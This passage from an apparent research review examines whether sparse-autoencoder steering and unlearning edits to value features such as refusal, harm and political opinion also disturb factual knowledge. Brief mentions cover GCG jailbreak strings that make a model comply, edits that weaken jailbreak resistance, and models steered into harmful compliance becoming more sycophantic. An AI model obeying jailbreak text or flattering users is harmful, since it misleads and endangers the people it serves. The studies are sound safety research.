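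The smallest groups are narrow dictionaries, though, so they are prone to hedging. In the hedging study, Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption but increased hedging. Adjusting how much each group counts in the loss gives a better balance but doesn't eliminate either problem. A general harm latent in a small group could thus activate on every harmful topic and still contain a bit of each common topic's feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested loss does not ensure that the same useful latents reappear when someone retrains the SAE.

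The dictionary may also lack specific latents. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a toy case in which the dictionary already has the general latent and a specific feature adds a component of strength α. Activating a latent for that component reduces the squared error by α² but adds a penalty λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is below α². If the nerve-agent component is weak or the penalty is high, the dictionary will therefore represent the harm and leave out the fact. An edit then preserves the fact only if the editor adds the reconstruction error back. The analysis assumes that the general latent lines up with the general feature, which hedging could prevent.

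Another design addresses a cause of splitting that has nothing to do with topics. Some features need more than one dimension, such as the months of the year, which language models can arrange in a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE then needs many latents if it can activate only a few at once. For a feature with d dimensions, k active latents (k less than d) and a small permitted error ε, the number of latents grows at least as fast as

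(1/ε)^((d−k)/k).

With one active latent, halving the error at least doubles the number of latents this bound requires in two dimensions and quadruples it in three. Harm could plausibly be a multidimensional feature, since it varies in severity, in kind and in who suffers it. If so, it would split even if the model represented it completely separately from facts.

Their SAEs replace single directions with small groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral-7B, an ordinary SAE had 77 latents that responded to the names of months, while theirs had 8 groups, one of which contained all the months arranged in a ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, the groups also showed less absorption for families of concepts than an ordinary SAE with the same budget, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

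Such a group might let an editor change harm as a whole instead of collecting its fragments. However, groups could also bring back the incentive to combine features, because one group that contains both p and c can rebuild a nerve-agent text by itself, whereas separate groups for harm and nerve agents would both have to be active. Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that limits how many dimensions a group uses, which may or may not be enough to keep harm and nerve agents in separate groups. Before removing the harm group, an editor would have to check whether it also contains directions for particular topics.

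## What else changes when a value feature is amplified or suppressed?

If a latent for a value also encodes facts, amplifying or suppressing it should change how a model answers factual questions. Researchers can test this by steering the model and then giving it a standard test of factual knowledge. Some have also tested whether steering one value changes others, such as whether amplifying a model's opposition to abortion makes it more opposed to immigration. Such changes show that values are entangled with one another, but only new errors on factual questions would suggest that values are entangled with facts.

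In most of the experiments below, the value-relevant feature is a disposition, such as refusing requests or favouring a political position.

### A refusal latent that lowered exam scores

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, better at refusing dangerous requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer. To find refusal latents, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each latent in turn, fixing its activation at a constant value, and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests.

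Latent 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most. The table shows its effects on the full benchmark and on three tests of ability. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that the model must solve in writing.

| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
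| Refusals of safe prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the three tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. The losses also extended to every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics. Greater caution does not necessarily make a model worse at exams either. A system prompt asking for responsible behaviour raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 69.5 percent and left the MMLU score at 68.0 percent.

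The steered model had become much more likely to pick answer C than any other, which may explain its large drop in MMLU without a large loss of knowledge. Always answering C gets about 25 percent of four-option questions right. If steering made Phi-3 answer C regardless of the question three quarters of the time and left its other answers alone, its score would fall from 68.8 to 36 percent without any loss of knowledge.

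The GSM8K result also exaggerates the damage, because one mistake in a long solution can lead to a wrong final answer. If each problem takes five steps, reducing the success rate per step from 96 to 81 percent is enough to lower the score from 82 to 35 percent.

### The philosophy latent

These losses could occur because refusal is entangled with knowledge in Phi-3, or because any large change to the activations damages the model, whatever the latent represents.

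O'Brien and colleagues amplified a latent for Western philosophy. The steered model brought up philosophy unprompted, and in one answer it claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores also fell, in some cases further than with the refusal latent. The researchers conclude that the losses come from the limitations of feature steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability.

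This is the most informative control in the study, but it is only one latent, and not a neutral one, since it came from the same refusal of the Molotov request as the refusal latent. In the 250-prompt search, clamping it at 12 lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58 to 34 percent and raised refusals of safe ones from about 6 to 30 percent. Clamping a latent for an academic topic had nearly removed the model's ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The model may have been rambling, and the automatic judge may have mistaken some of the rambling for refusals. If not, editing a topic latent disturbed a value.

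### The same range for food and prejudice

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had better controls. The researchers steered the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents, one at a time, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured knowledge with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Scores changed little between −5 and 5, but beyond that range they dropped sharply and the answers became less relevant. When the researchers set a latent for gender bias awareness to 12 and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse, its completion was about men in elementary teaching.

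The safe range was about the same for all 29 latents. Most of them concern prejudice, politics or neutrality, but the list in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) also includes latents for Asian food and for American history and culture. If latents for values were unusually entangled with knowledge, they should have damaged the scores at lower strengths than the Asian food latent did, but apparently they didn't.

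However, the comparison is coarse. It uses only nine strengths, so two latents could have rather different limits and still seem to share a range. The researchers also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, and acknowledge that the resulting noise could hide subtle effects.

### Equal refusals, unequal damage

The appendix to the Phi-3 study contains results that count against both explanations in their simplest form.

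O'Brien and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two refusal latents at several strengths. At the strengths below, the two latents happen to produce the same refusal rate for unsafe prompts. If refusing more were itself tied to knowing less, both latents should have lowered the scores equally.

| | Unsteered | Latent 22992 at 2.5 | Latent 28305 at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 59.8% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
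| Refusals of safe prompts | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 68.7% | 52.8% | 67.3% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 38.9% | 76.6% |

Latent 22992 halved the GSM8K score, while latent 28305 hardly affected it. So Llama can refuse more often without becoming much worse at mathematics, and most of the loss with latent 22992 must come from its other effects.

The damage depends on which latent is clamped, not only on how far clamping moves the activations. In Phi-3, clamping latent 22373 at 12 lowered the model's score by 33 points on MMLU and 47 on GSM8K, while clamping another refusal latent, 20528, at the same value lowered the scores by 11 and 6. Both clamps moved the activations about equally far, because the SAE's decoder directions had length 1. Most of the damage came from clamping rather than from using the SAE. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the activations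 with the SAE's reconstruction and clamped nothing, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and the other two scores rose slightly.

The damage therefore depends on which latent is changed. Each latent may write a different mixture of refusal and other features, as we would expect from hedging and absorption. Alternatively, later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others, similar to what Ponkshe and colleagues suggest for weight changes. Both explanations fit the differences between latents, and neither requires the model to store refusal and facts along overlapping directions.

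The damage also grew faster than the strength of the edit. Doubling the clamp on Llama's latent 28305 from 1 to 2 increased the drop in MMLU score from 1.1 to 4.6 points, and doubling it again increased the drop to 27.9. With the other latent clamped at 6, Llama scored 3.7 percent. Guessing at random would score about 25 percent, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

Weak edits could be useful with little effect on the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested Phi-3 against GCG attacks, which add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request so that the model complies. Clamping both of Phi-3's refusal latents at 4 cut the attacks' success rate from 54 to 13 percent. The model's MMLU score fell by 3 points and its GSM8K score rose by 2.

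### What would decide between the explanations

A single control latent is not enough to tell whether refusal is special, because latents evidently differ a lot in the damage they do. Researchers would need to test many latents and random directions, all scaled to the same length. O'Brien and colleagues clamped all 52 of their candidates at 12, but for most of them they measured only refusals. Refusals of unsafe prompts changed by less than 10 points for 39 of them. Running MMLU and GSM8K on all 52 would show how much damage is typical. If the latents that increase refusals did more damage than most of the others, refusal would probably be entangled with ability. Otherwise, large edits in general would better explain the damage.

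The pattern of errors would also help identify the cause. Errors concentrated on facts related to the value would suggest that the features overlap because their meanings are related, while scattered errors would suggest that the model has too few dimensions to keep unrelated features separate. If steering only disrupts how the model answers, errors should vary with the test's format and the answer's length. Researchers could check this by shuffling the options and by scoring the text of each option instead of its letter.

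Researchers could also test whether a probe can still read the right answer from a later layer when the edited model gives the wrong one. If it can, the edit interfered with expressing the fact but left the fact itself in place. They would have to correct the probe's reading for the shift that the steering vector adds.

### One opinion moves another

Side effects on other values appeared even at strengths that barely affected Claude's exam scores. The anti-abortion latent is the clearest case. As its strength went from −5 to 5, the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions rose by 50 percentage points. The share of anti-immigration answers rose by about 22 points, although the latent does not seem to activate on text about immigration. A latent for the idea of immigrants taking jobs changed that share by only about 4 points.

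Anthropic found a similar spillover with the latent for gender bias awareness. Over the same range, this latent increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Some spillovers were beneficial, such as that of a latent for presenting multiple perspectives, which tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested while accuracy on the benchmark held steady.

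Prompts had much the same effect as changing the latent, so the shift in immigration answers does not by itself show that the directions for abortion and immigration overlap. Durmus and colleagues told the model in its prompt either that it generally supported abortion rights or that it generally opposed abortion. Anti-abortion answers rose from 13 percent with the supportive prompt to 83 percent with the opposing one, and anti-immigration answers rose from 16 to 51 percent. The effect on immigration was half as large as the effect on abortion, a slightly higher proportion than with the latent.

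The most likely explanation is that the model has learned which opinions tend to go together and infers one from another, which would be entanglement through co-occurrence. This may or may not involve overlapping directions, since a later computation could make the same inference. The pattern was not entirely regular, because a prompt expressing strong support for abortion rights produced 41 percent anti-immigration answers, far more than the milder prompt did.

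Steering with a latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of neutrality, but a model choosing between two options at random would also reach 50 percent.

The contrast between shifting opinions and stable exam scores suggests that values are more entangled with one another than with facts. But part of this contrast may reflect how confident the model was in each answer before the edit. An edit strong enough to lower the probability of an answer from 55 to 43 percent would lower a 95 percent answer only to about 92. Nearly evenly split opinions will therefore shift more than well-known facts, even if the edit affects both equally. A fair comparison would use opinions and facts about which the model is equally confident.

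### Seventeen values in a questionnaire

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, looked for side effects across 17 values, including achievement, empathy and social cynicism. They scored Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT on each value by averaging the models' answers to yes-or-no questions. They then changed the answers either by telling the model to play a character with a given name, gender, job and personality type, or by taking a latent that was highly active on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplying its activation on those words by 100.

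They used the resulting scores to build a causal graph for each model with the Peter–Clark algorithm. The algorithm first links every pair of values, then removes a link if the two values vary independently once certain others are held fixed. It then determines the direction of as many remaining links as possible. An arrow from one value to another represents a prediction that changing the first will change the second.

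Using new characters and new questions, they checked how often other values changed when a target value did.

| Model | Method | Values the graph predicted would change | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Character prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Llama | Character prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Llama | SAE latents | 0.74 | 0.46 |

When a latent changed the target value, it also changed about half of the values that should have stayed the same according to the graph. Prompts changed these values only slightly more often. In Gemma, the graph didn't help much in predicting the side effects of latents, since the values it predicted would change did so only 6 percentage points more often than the rest.

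Kang and colleagues still consider latents more precise than prompts, because latents changed about 4 values on average, while prompts changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Both findings about latents can be true if latents differ widely. For example, if half of them changed nine values and the other half changed none, the average would be 4.5, yet whenever one value changed, eight of the other 16 would too. The figures for Gemma's prompts are harder to reconcile. If a character changes 14.6 of the 17 values on average, most pairs of values should change together far more often than 56 to 69 percent of the time. The average presumably comes from a different set of questions or uses a different definition.

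These rates are also hard to interpret because any difference in the average score counts as a change, and a score in the test could be based on only six or seven questions. If each of six answers had a 10 percent chance of flipping for reasons unrelated to the value, the score would change nearly half the time. Some of the apparent side effects could therefore be ordinary instability. To check, researchers could amplify latents for something irrelevant, such as punctuation, and count the changes in the same way.

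The choice of latents may also have broadened the effects. A latent that is active on "your values" may represent the word "values" or values in general. Similarly, many of the latents that Liga and colleagues examined turned out to detect the word "morally".

Kang and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, so their results concern only how values are entangled with one another. The steered models seem to have stayed about as coherent as before. Gemma's reasoning contradicted its answer in 18 percent of responses before steering and 20 percent after, while Llama's did so in 15 percent both before and after.

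### Side effects across seven areas

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured values and factual accuracy in the same experiments. They used directions estimated from contrasting examples rather than SAE latents, and compared five ways of finding and applying those directions. The main models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and tested it on 17 datasets in seven areas.

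They summarise the side effects as

E = √( (1/N) Σ (y′ − y)² ),

where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and N is the number of datasets outside the targeted area. The squares give large changes extra weight. A 20-point change on one of 16 datasets and no change on the others gives E = 5, while the plain average change would be 1.25.

The values that shifted the most were social behaviours, such as flattering users and trying to prolong conversations, and normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views. When a model was steered to comply with harmful requests, it consistently became more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. The effect of this steering on moral judgement ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

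When Siu and colleagues steered the models to stop contradicting the text they were given, Gemma shifted to the political left and Llama to the right. Chance overlaps would explain these opposite shifts better than related meaning would, but two models are too few to establish this, and the shifts could also come from incidental properties of the estimated directions.

Scores on two reasoning tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, changed by less than 2 percent on average. ARC-Challenge is more informative because its questions are easier, while GPQA is so hard that small models probably score too low on it to drop much further. These small changes are the best sign in the newer work that an edit to a disposition can leave abilities largely intact. But scores on tests closer to factual accuracy were less stable. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen, and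 TruthfulQA scores shifted in some models when they became more compliant.

Siu and colleagues had also discarded the most disruptive edits in advance. They measured how much each candidate edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions and rejected any edit with a KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, overall side effects often more than doubled. The small changes in reasoning therefore show that researchers can find edits that leave reasoning mostly intact, but not that editing a typical value direction would do the same.

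The ranking of areas may also partly reflect noise. One of the tests of social behaviour has only 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judges the answers. If changes in wording caused by steering randomly reversed the verdict on 30 percent of the prompts, the score would typically move by about 5 points. Random reversals on 10 percent of the 500 ARC questions would move that score by only about 1.4 points. Because the formula squares each change, random movements up and down add to E instead of cancelling out. Such noise cannot explain effects that recur in the same direction across models, such as the increase in sycophancy.

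In the experiments, the two methods that removed a direction increased compliance with harmful requests much more, relative to their side effects, than the three that added one. This was mainly because the additive methods often failed to increase compliance at all. For reducing bias, however, one of the additive methods had the best ratio of effect to side effects in two of the three models.

### Losing marks for being funny

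The largest losses of factual accuracy in the newer work came from edits that had little to do with ethics. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A user describes the desired behaviour, and Auto Steer generates examples with and without it, finds SAE latents that distinguish the two sets, and chooses how strongly to activate each latent.

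The researchers used 14 descriptions, such as humorous, concise, empathetic, persuasive and misleading. Under each description, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the same 171 MMLU questions, three from every subject, and told the models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
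|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Neither | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Neither | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than a prompt did, but it cost the smaller model 20 points of accuracy compared with prompting and the larger one 13.5. (A prompt made almost no difference to either accuracy or coherence.)

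As with the philosophy latent, a morally neutral change of topic or style could do more damage than a change that matters for safety. In the 8B model, steering towards persuasiveness left accuracy at 61 percent, within the margin of error of the unsteered score. Steering towards humour lowered it to 32 percent, and steering towards an educational and accessible style lowered it to 25 percent.

Incoherence probably explains much of the loss in accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, and incoherent responses often lacked one. But across individual responses, coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3, so the coherence rating accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in accuracy. The study used only the tool's default strength, and weaker edits might have harmed performance much less, as they did in Phi-3 and Claude. The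 study did not test whether steering one behaviour changed the model's other values.

The 8B model's accuracy was 25 percent when the researchers only steered it towards an educational style, but recovered to 51 percent when they also asked for that style in the prompt. With the emotional style, it recovered from 33 to 51 percent. The prompt supplied no answers to the exam questions, so if the edits were the same in both conditions, the model must still have had much of the knowledge that it seemed to have lost. Its accuracy remained well below the unsteered level, so some facts may have become inaccessible. Comparing its answers to each question across the conditions would show whether it kept missing the same ones.

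## Can a value edit be confined to the value?

Latents that change a model's behaviour equally can do very different amounts of damage, so an editor has some control over side effects. The editor can remove unwanted parts from a steering vector, choose latents more carefully, or apply the edit only to some inputs. Changing the weights makes an edit permanent, but it can also affect related inputs.

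In most of the work below, the value-relevant feature is a disposition, such as refusing requests. In the work on hazardous knowledge, the feature is harm, and the knowledge researchers want to remove is itself factual.

### Projecting facts out of the edit

Let v be a unit direction for a value, u a unit direction for a fact worth protecting, and c the cosine between them. The editor can subtract the part of v that lies along u:

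v′ = v − (v·u)u = v − cu.

Since v′·u = 0, steering along v′ at any strength leaves the reading along u unchanged. To protect several facts, the editor uses v′ = v − UUᵀv, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the facts' directions.

If the value and the fact are correlated, removing the fact's component from the steering vector also removes part of the value. Steering along v′ with strength a raises the value's reading by a(1 − c²) instead of a. Restoring the full effect requires a longer vector, which disturbs every unprotected feature more.

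| Cosine between value and fact | Effect on the value that remains | Vector length needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 1.03 times the original |
| 0.70 | 51% | 1.40 times |
| 0.94 | 12% | 2.93 times |

Superposition limits how many facts an editor can protect by projection. Protecting 2,000 independent directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions removes about half the effect of a typical value direction, and protecting 4,096 removes all of it. Projection therefore suits a short list of important facts. The editor should also project out the direction that later layers read, which may differ from the one that represents the fact. Even then, the edit can still affect the fact through a later computation that the value and the fact share.

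In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether projection could stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while keeping their refusals of harmful ones. The method, partial orthogonalisation, estimates one direction for refusing the harmless requests and another for refusing the harmful ones. It then projects the second direction out of the first and removes what remains of the first from the activations.

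They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related properties, in this case the refusal of harmful requests. Robustness specificity means that it preserves those related properties even under unusual conditions, such as jailbreaks. The table gives changes in percentage points and includes steering along a difference of means for comparison.

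| Model | MMLU, projection | Safety on plain harmful requests, projection | Safety under jailbreaks, projection | Safety under jailbreaks, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1 | −3 | −25 | −28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −2 | +5 | −12 | −16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2 | +1 | −9 | −15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | +4 | −10 | −16 |

Projection preserved knowledge and ordinary refusals but weakened resistance to jailbreaks. It weakened that resistance less than the difference of means did, though it also changed the target behaviour less in three of the four models on one of the two tests. Resistance probably fell because jailbreak wording makes the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. In Qwen, the activations for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones, at least in the two main directions of variation. A control direction estimated from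 undisguised requests would not protect the model's ability to refuse disguised ones.

In an experiment more closely related to factual knowledge, Goyal and Daumé also steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models still recalled facts accurately when given no text, so the edit had left their knowledge in place, but irrelevant or misleading text caused errors more often than before.

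### Choosing a vector by its measured effects

Projection requires the editor to know in advance what needs protection. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) began by measuring the effects of steering. They steered Gemma-2-2B, ran the generated text back through the model, and recorded how much the average activation of each sparse autoencoder latent had changed. Steering with a latent for months unexpectedly made the model write the digits of years, because the latent is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January".

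They repeated this for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear rule, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the changes ŷ from the vector x. To increase latent j, their method (SAE-TS) uses the vector

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖,

rescaled to length 1. Mⱼ is column j of M, the direction that increases latent j fastest. The second term subtracts a direction associated with b, the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector.

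GPT-4o-mini rated how well the steered text covered a chosen topic or attitude and how coherent it was. The product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36 for SAE-TS, 0.22 for a difference of means and 0.13 for the latent's own decoder direction. SAE-TS scored highest on seven of the nine tasks, most of which were topics such as London and weddings. The steered models were base models without instruction training.

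The formula removes only the side effects common to most steering vectors. Steering with Mⱼ also changes any other latent k in proportion to Mⱼ·Mₖ, so if the columns for harm and toxicology overlap, targeting harm still affects toxicology. An editor could project out a few such columns, but not all 16,384, because the space has only 2,304 dimensions. The measurements may also miss factual errors, since a false sentence about Paris probably activates much the same latents as a true one.

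### Selecting latents from contrasting responses

Another option is to compare responses that show the desired behaviour with responses that don't. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used harmful and harmless responses to harmful prompts. If a latent fires with probability p₁ on one set and p₂ on the other, its power to separate them is

J = H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − ½H(p₁) − ½H(p₂),

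where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A latent that fires on 90 percent of one set and 10 percent of the other scores 0.53 bits, and one that fires equally often on both scores zero.

Morise chose latents by estimating how much a small push along each latent's decoder direction would shift the firing rates of all latents towards the harmless set. A latent can do well on this measure without separating the sets itself, because its decoder direction overlaps with directions that other latents read. Morise's baseline method comes close to simply picking the latents that separate the sets best.

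On jailbreak prompts, this selection gave Llama-3.1-8B the best overall safety scores of the steering methods compared, and fluency stayed high. But six of the ten most influential latents fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Ordinary medical advice often contains such phrases, so the edit might well change harmless answers too. Morise did not measure factual accuracy here.

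Choosing latents that separate the sets well risks selecting latents for technical knowledge. Harmful responses contain technical details that refusals leave out, so a latent for chemical procedures would separate the two sets well. The editor could guard against this by adding harmless technical text as a third set and rejecting any latent that fires on it.

### Editing split latents together

If a harm latent has split into narrower latents by topic, the editor can remove the average of their decoder directions, in which the shared harm outweighs the separate topics. Suppose ten latents each write equal amounts of harm and of their own topic, and the topics are unrelated. On a harmful text about one of the ten topics, this edit removes all of the harm and keeps 90 percent of the topic, but it gives each of the other nine topics a false reading of −0.1. On a harmful text about an eleventh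 topic, it leaves 9 percent of the harm.

Groups of latents chosen for different concepts can also overlap, so editing one affects the other. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes an SAE for image generators trained to avoid this. The training eliminated the overlap and made the groups' decoder directions less similar. It is unclear whether the same training would separate harm from chemistry in a language model, where the two are related in meaning.

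### Editing only relevant inputs

An edit can be switched on for only some texts, so that it does no damage to answers elsewhere. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) measure the share of a text's tokens on which at least one of the chosen latents is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, they clamp all the chosen latents to a negative value at every token. Otherwise they change nothing. They set the threshold so that about 5 percent of ordinary encyclopedia text would exceed it.

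*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports results for another gated edit on WMDP, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The edit lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point.

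A gate prevents an edit's side effects only on inputs that don't open it. A question about storing a poison safely would probably open a gate meant for poisoning, and the edit's side effects would all apply to the answer. Disguised requests may leave the gate closed, so that the edit isn't applied when it is needed. Gates are also of little use for a disposition such as sycophancy, which can show up in any conversation.

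### How a change to the weights spreads

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the steering vector, so a developer who releases a model openly needs an edit that lasts. Suppose a weight matrix W turns the unit direction wᵢ into an output yᵢ, and the editor wants yᵢ′ instead. The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)wᵢᵀ.

Another direction wⱼ then receives

ΔW wⱼ = (wᵢ·wⱼ)(yᵢ′ − yᵢ).

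If an edit changes how the model responds to a direction wᵢ, a second direction whose cosine with wᵢ is 0.25 gets a quarter of the change. For example, an edit that makes the model refuse harmful requests would also push text about lethal compounds a quarter of the way towards refusal, even if nobody has asked for anything harmful. The edit has no effect on inputs perpendicular to wᵢ, whereas a steering vector shifts every input it is added to.

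In unlearning studies, where researchers train a model to forget certain examples, the damage also depends on closeness. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that performance fell most on the retained examples whose internal representations were nearest to those of the forgotten ones. It proposes training more heavily on those neighbours during unlearning. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, between unlearned image classifiers and ones retrained without the forgotten examples. Unlearning harmed performance on nearby examples that retraining would have preserved, so the harm was not an inevitable result of losing the data.

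### Does superposition limit the number of edits?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, claims that superposition makes it impossible for an edit to be both perfectly general, meaning that the edited feature always gets its new output, and perfectly local, meaning that no other feature's output changes. With m dimensions and α features per dimension, the theorem puts the average change in other features' outputs at no less than

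(C/√m)(1 − 1/α)‖yᵢ′ − yᵢ‖,

where C is a constant. Guo derives a budget from this. If each edit has size η and the model tolerates a total disturbance of τ, the number of safe edits is

K = τ√m / (Cη(1 − 1/α)).

For Llama-2-7B, K is about 13, given estimates of C = 1.10, η = 0.87 and α = 2.1, and a tolerance τ of 0.1.

If a model has more features than dimensions, an edit to one feature normally can't be confined to that feature. Confining it means adding a correction that cancels the edit's effect on all the other features. But those features' directions usually span the whole space, so a change that affects none of them can't affect the edited feature either.

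The size of the damage is less well supported. Guo assumes that no two directions overlap by more than C/√m, but proving a minimum amount of damage requires a lower bound on overlap. Under Guo's assumption, a feature could be perpendicular to all the others, and an editor could change it without affecting anything else. The proof uses random directions, which are a different case, since about 27 percent of random pairs would exceed the assumed limit for a C of 1.10. The conclusion does roughly hold for random directions. The best least-squares correction only reduces the typical disturbance to √(1 − 1/α) of its original size, or 0.72 here, which leaves a disturbance about 1 percent of the size of the edit.

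The budget also adds up the disturbances as if they all pushed in the same direction. If they were random, they would partly cancel, and their total would grow with the square root of the number of edits. The same inputs would then give a budget of about 85 edits instead of 13, and the budget would grow in proportion to the width. Guo's version fits a series of related edits better, because ten edits that each weaken harm could all push the same toxicology facts in the same direction.

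Guo tested the budget on Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts in a model's weights, and measured how many of 5,000 trivia facts the model retained.

| Number of edits | Facts retained, ROME | Facts retained, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

ROME's retention fell below 90 percent soon after the tenth edit, close to the predicted 13. For MEMIT, which spreads its edits over three layers, Guo predicts about 38. According to the thesis text, MEMIT's retention fell below 90 percent at around 25 edits, but by these figures it did so just after 15. ROME's agreement with the prediction also depends on the tolerance τ, since values from 0.05 to 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19 edits.

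The results for different widths are better evidence. Across four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, Guo predicted limits of 4.7, 6.2, 9.1 and 12.8 edits and observed about 5, 6, 9 and 13. The observed limits fit growth with the square root of the width much better than growth in proportion to the width, although the models differ in many other ways.

None of this shows that superposition caused the losses. Retention fell by roughly one point per edit from the start, which could also happen if each edit damaged the model generally. To test the superposition explanation, researchers would have to check whether the lost facts were the ones whose directions overlapped most with those of the edited facts.

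### Removing hazardous knowledge with latents

Hazardous knowledge is hard to remove cleanly because the editor wants to remove some biology and keep the rest. The WMDP questions are a reasonable proxy for this knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that two models scored about the same on these questions as on 122 withheld questions that were more sensitive, both before and after unlearning.

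Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, began with a single latent in Gemma-2B-IT that responds to text about a harmless topic, natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero did not change the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Clamping it at about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with over 99 percent probability. If clamping had simply removed the knowledge, one would not expect the model to switch from one confident answer to another.

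Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in Gemma-2-2B-IT and compared the results with those of RMU, which retrains some of a model's weights to scramble its activations on hazardous text. For a similar drop in WMDP accuracy, clamping did more damage than RMU to accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions about history, geography, computing and human ageing, but less to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They did not test harmless biology, where damage was most likely.

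Muhamed and colleagues' gate improved the trade-off. They tested Gemma-2-2B-IT on questions it had answered correctly whatever the order of the options. At settings that kept at least 99 percent of the model's MMLU score, the gated edit left 30 percent of the biosecurity answers correct, compared with 50 percent for RMU and 59 percent for Farrell and colleagues' ungated clamping. But the MMLU questions came from the same four subjects, which don't include biology, so a gate that opened on every biology question would have scored just as well.

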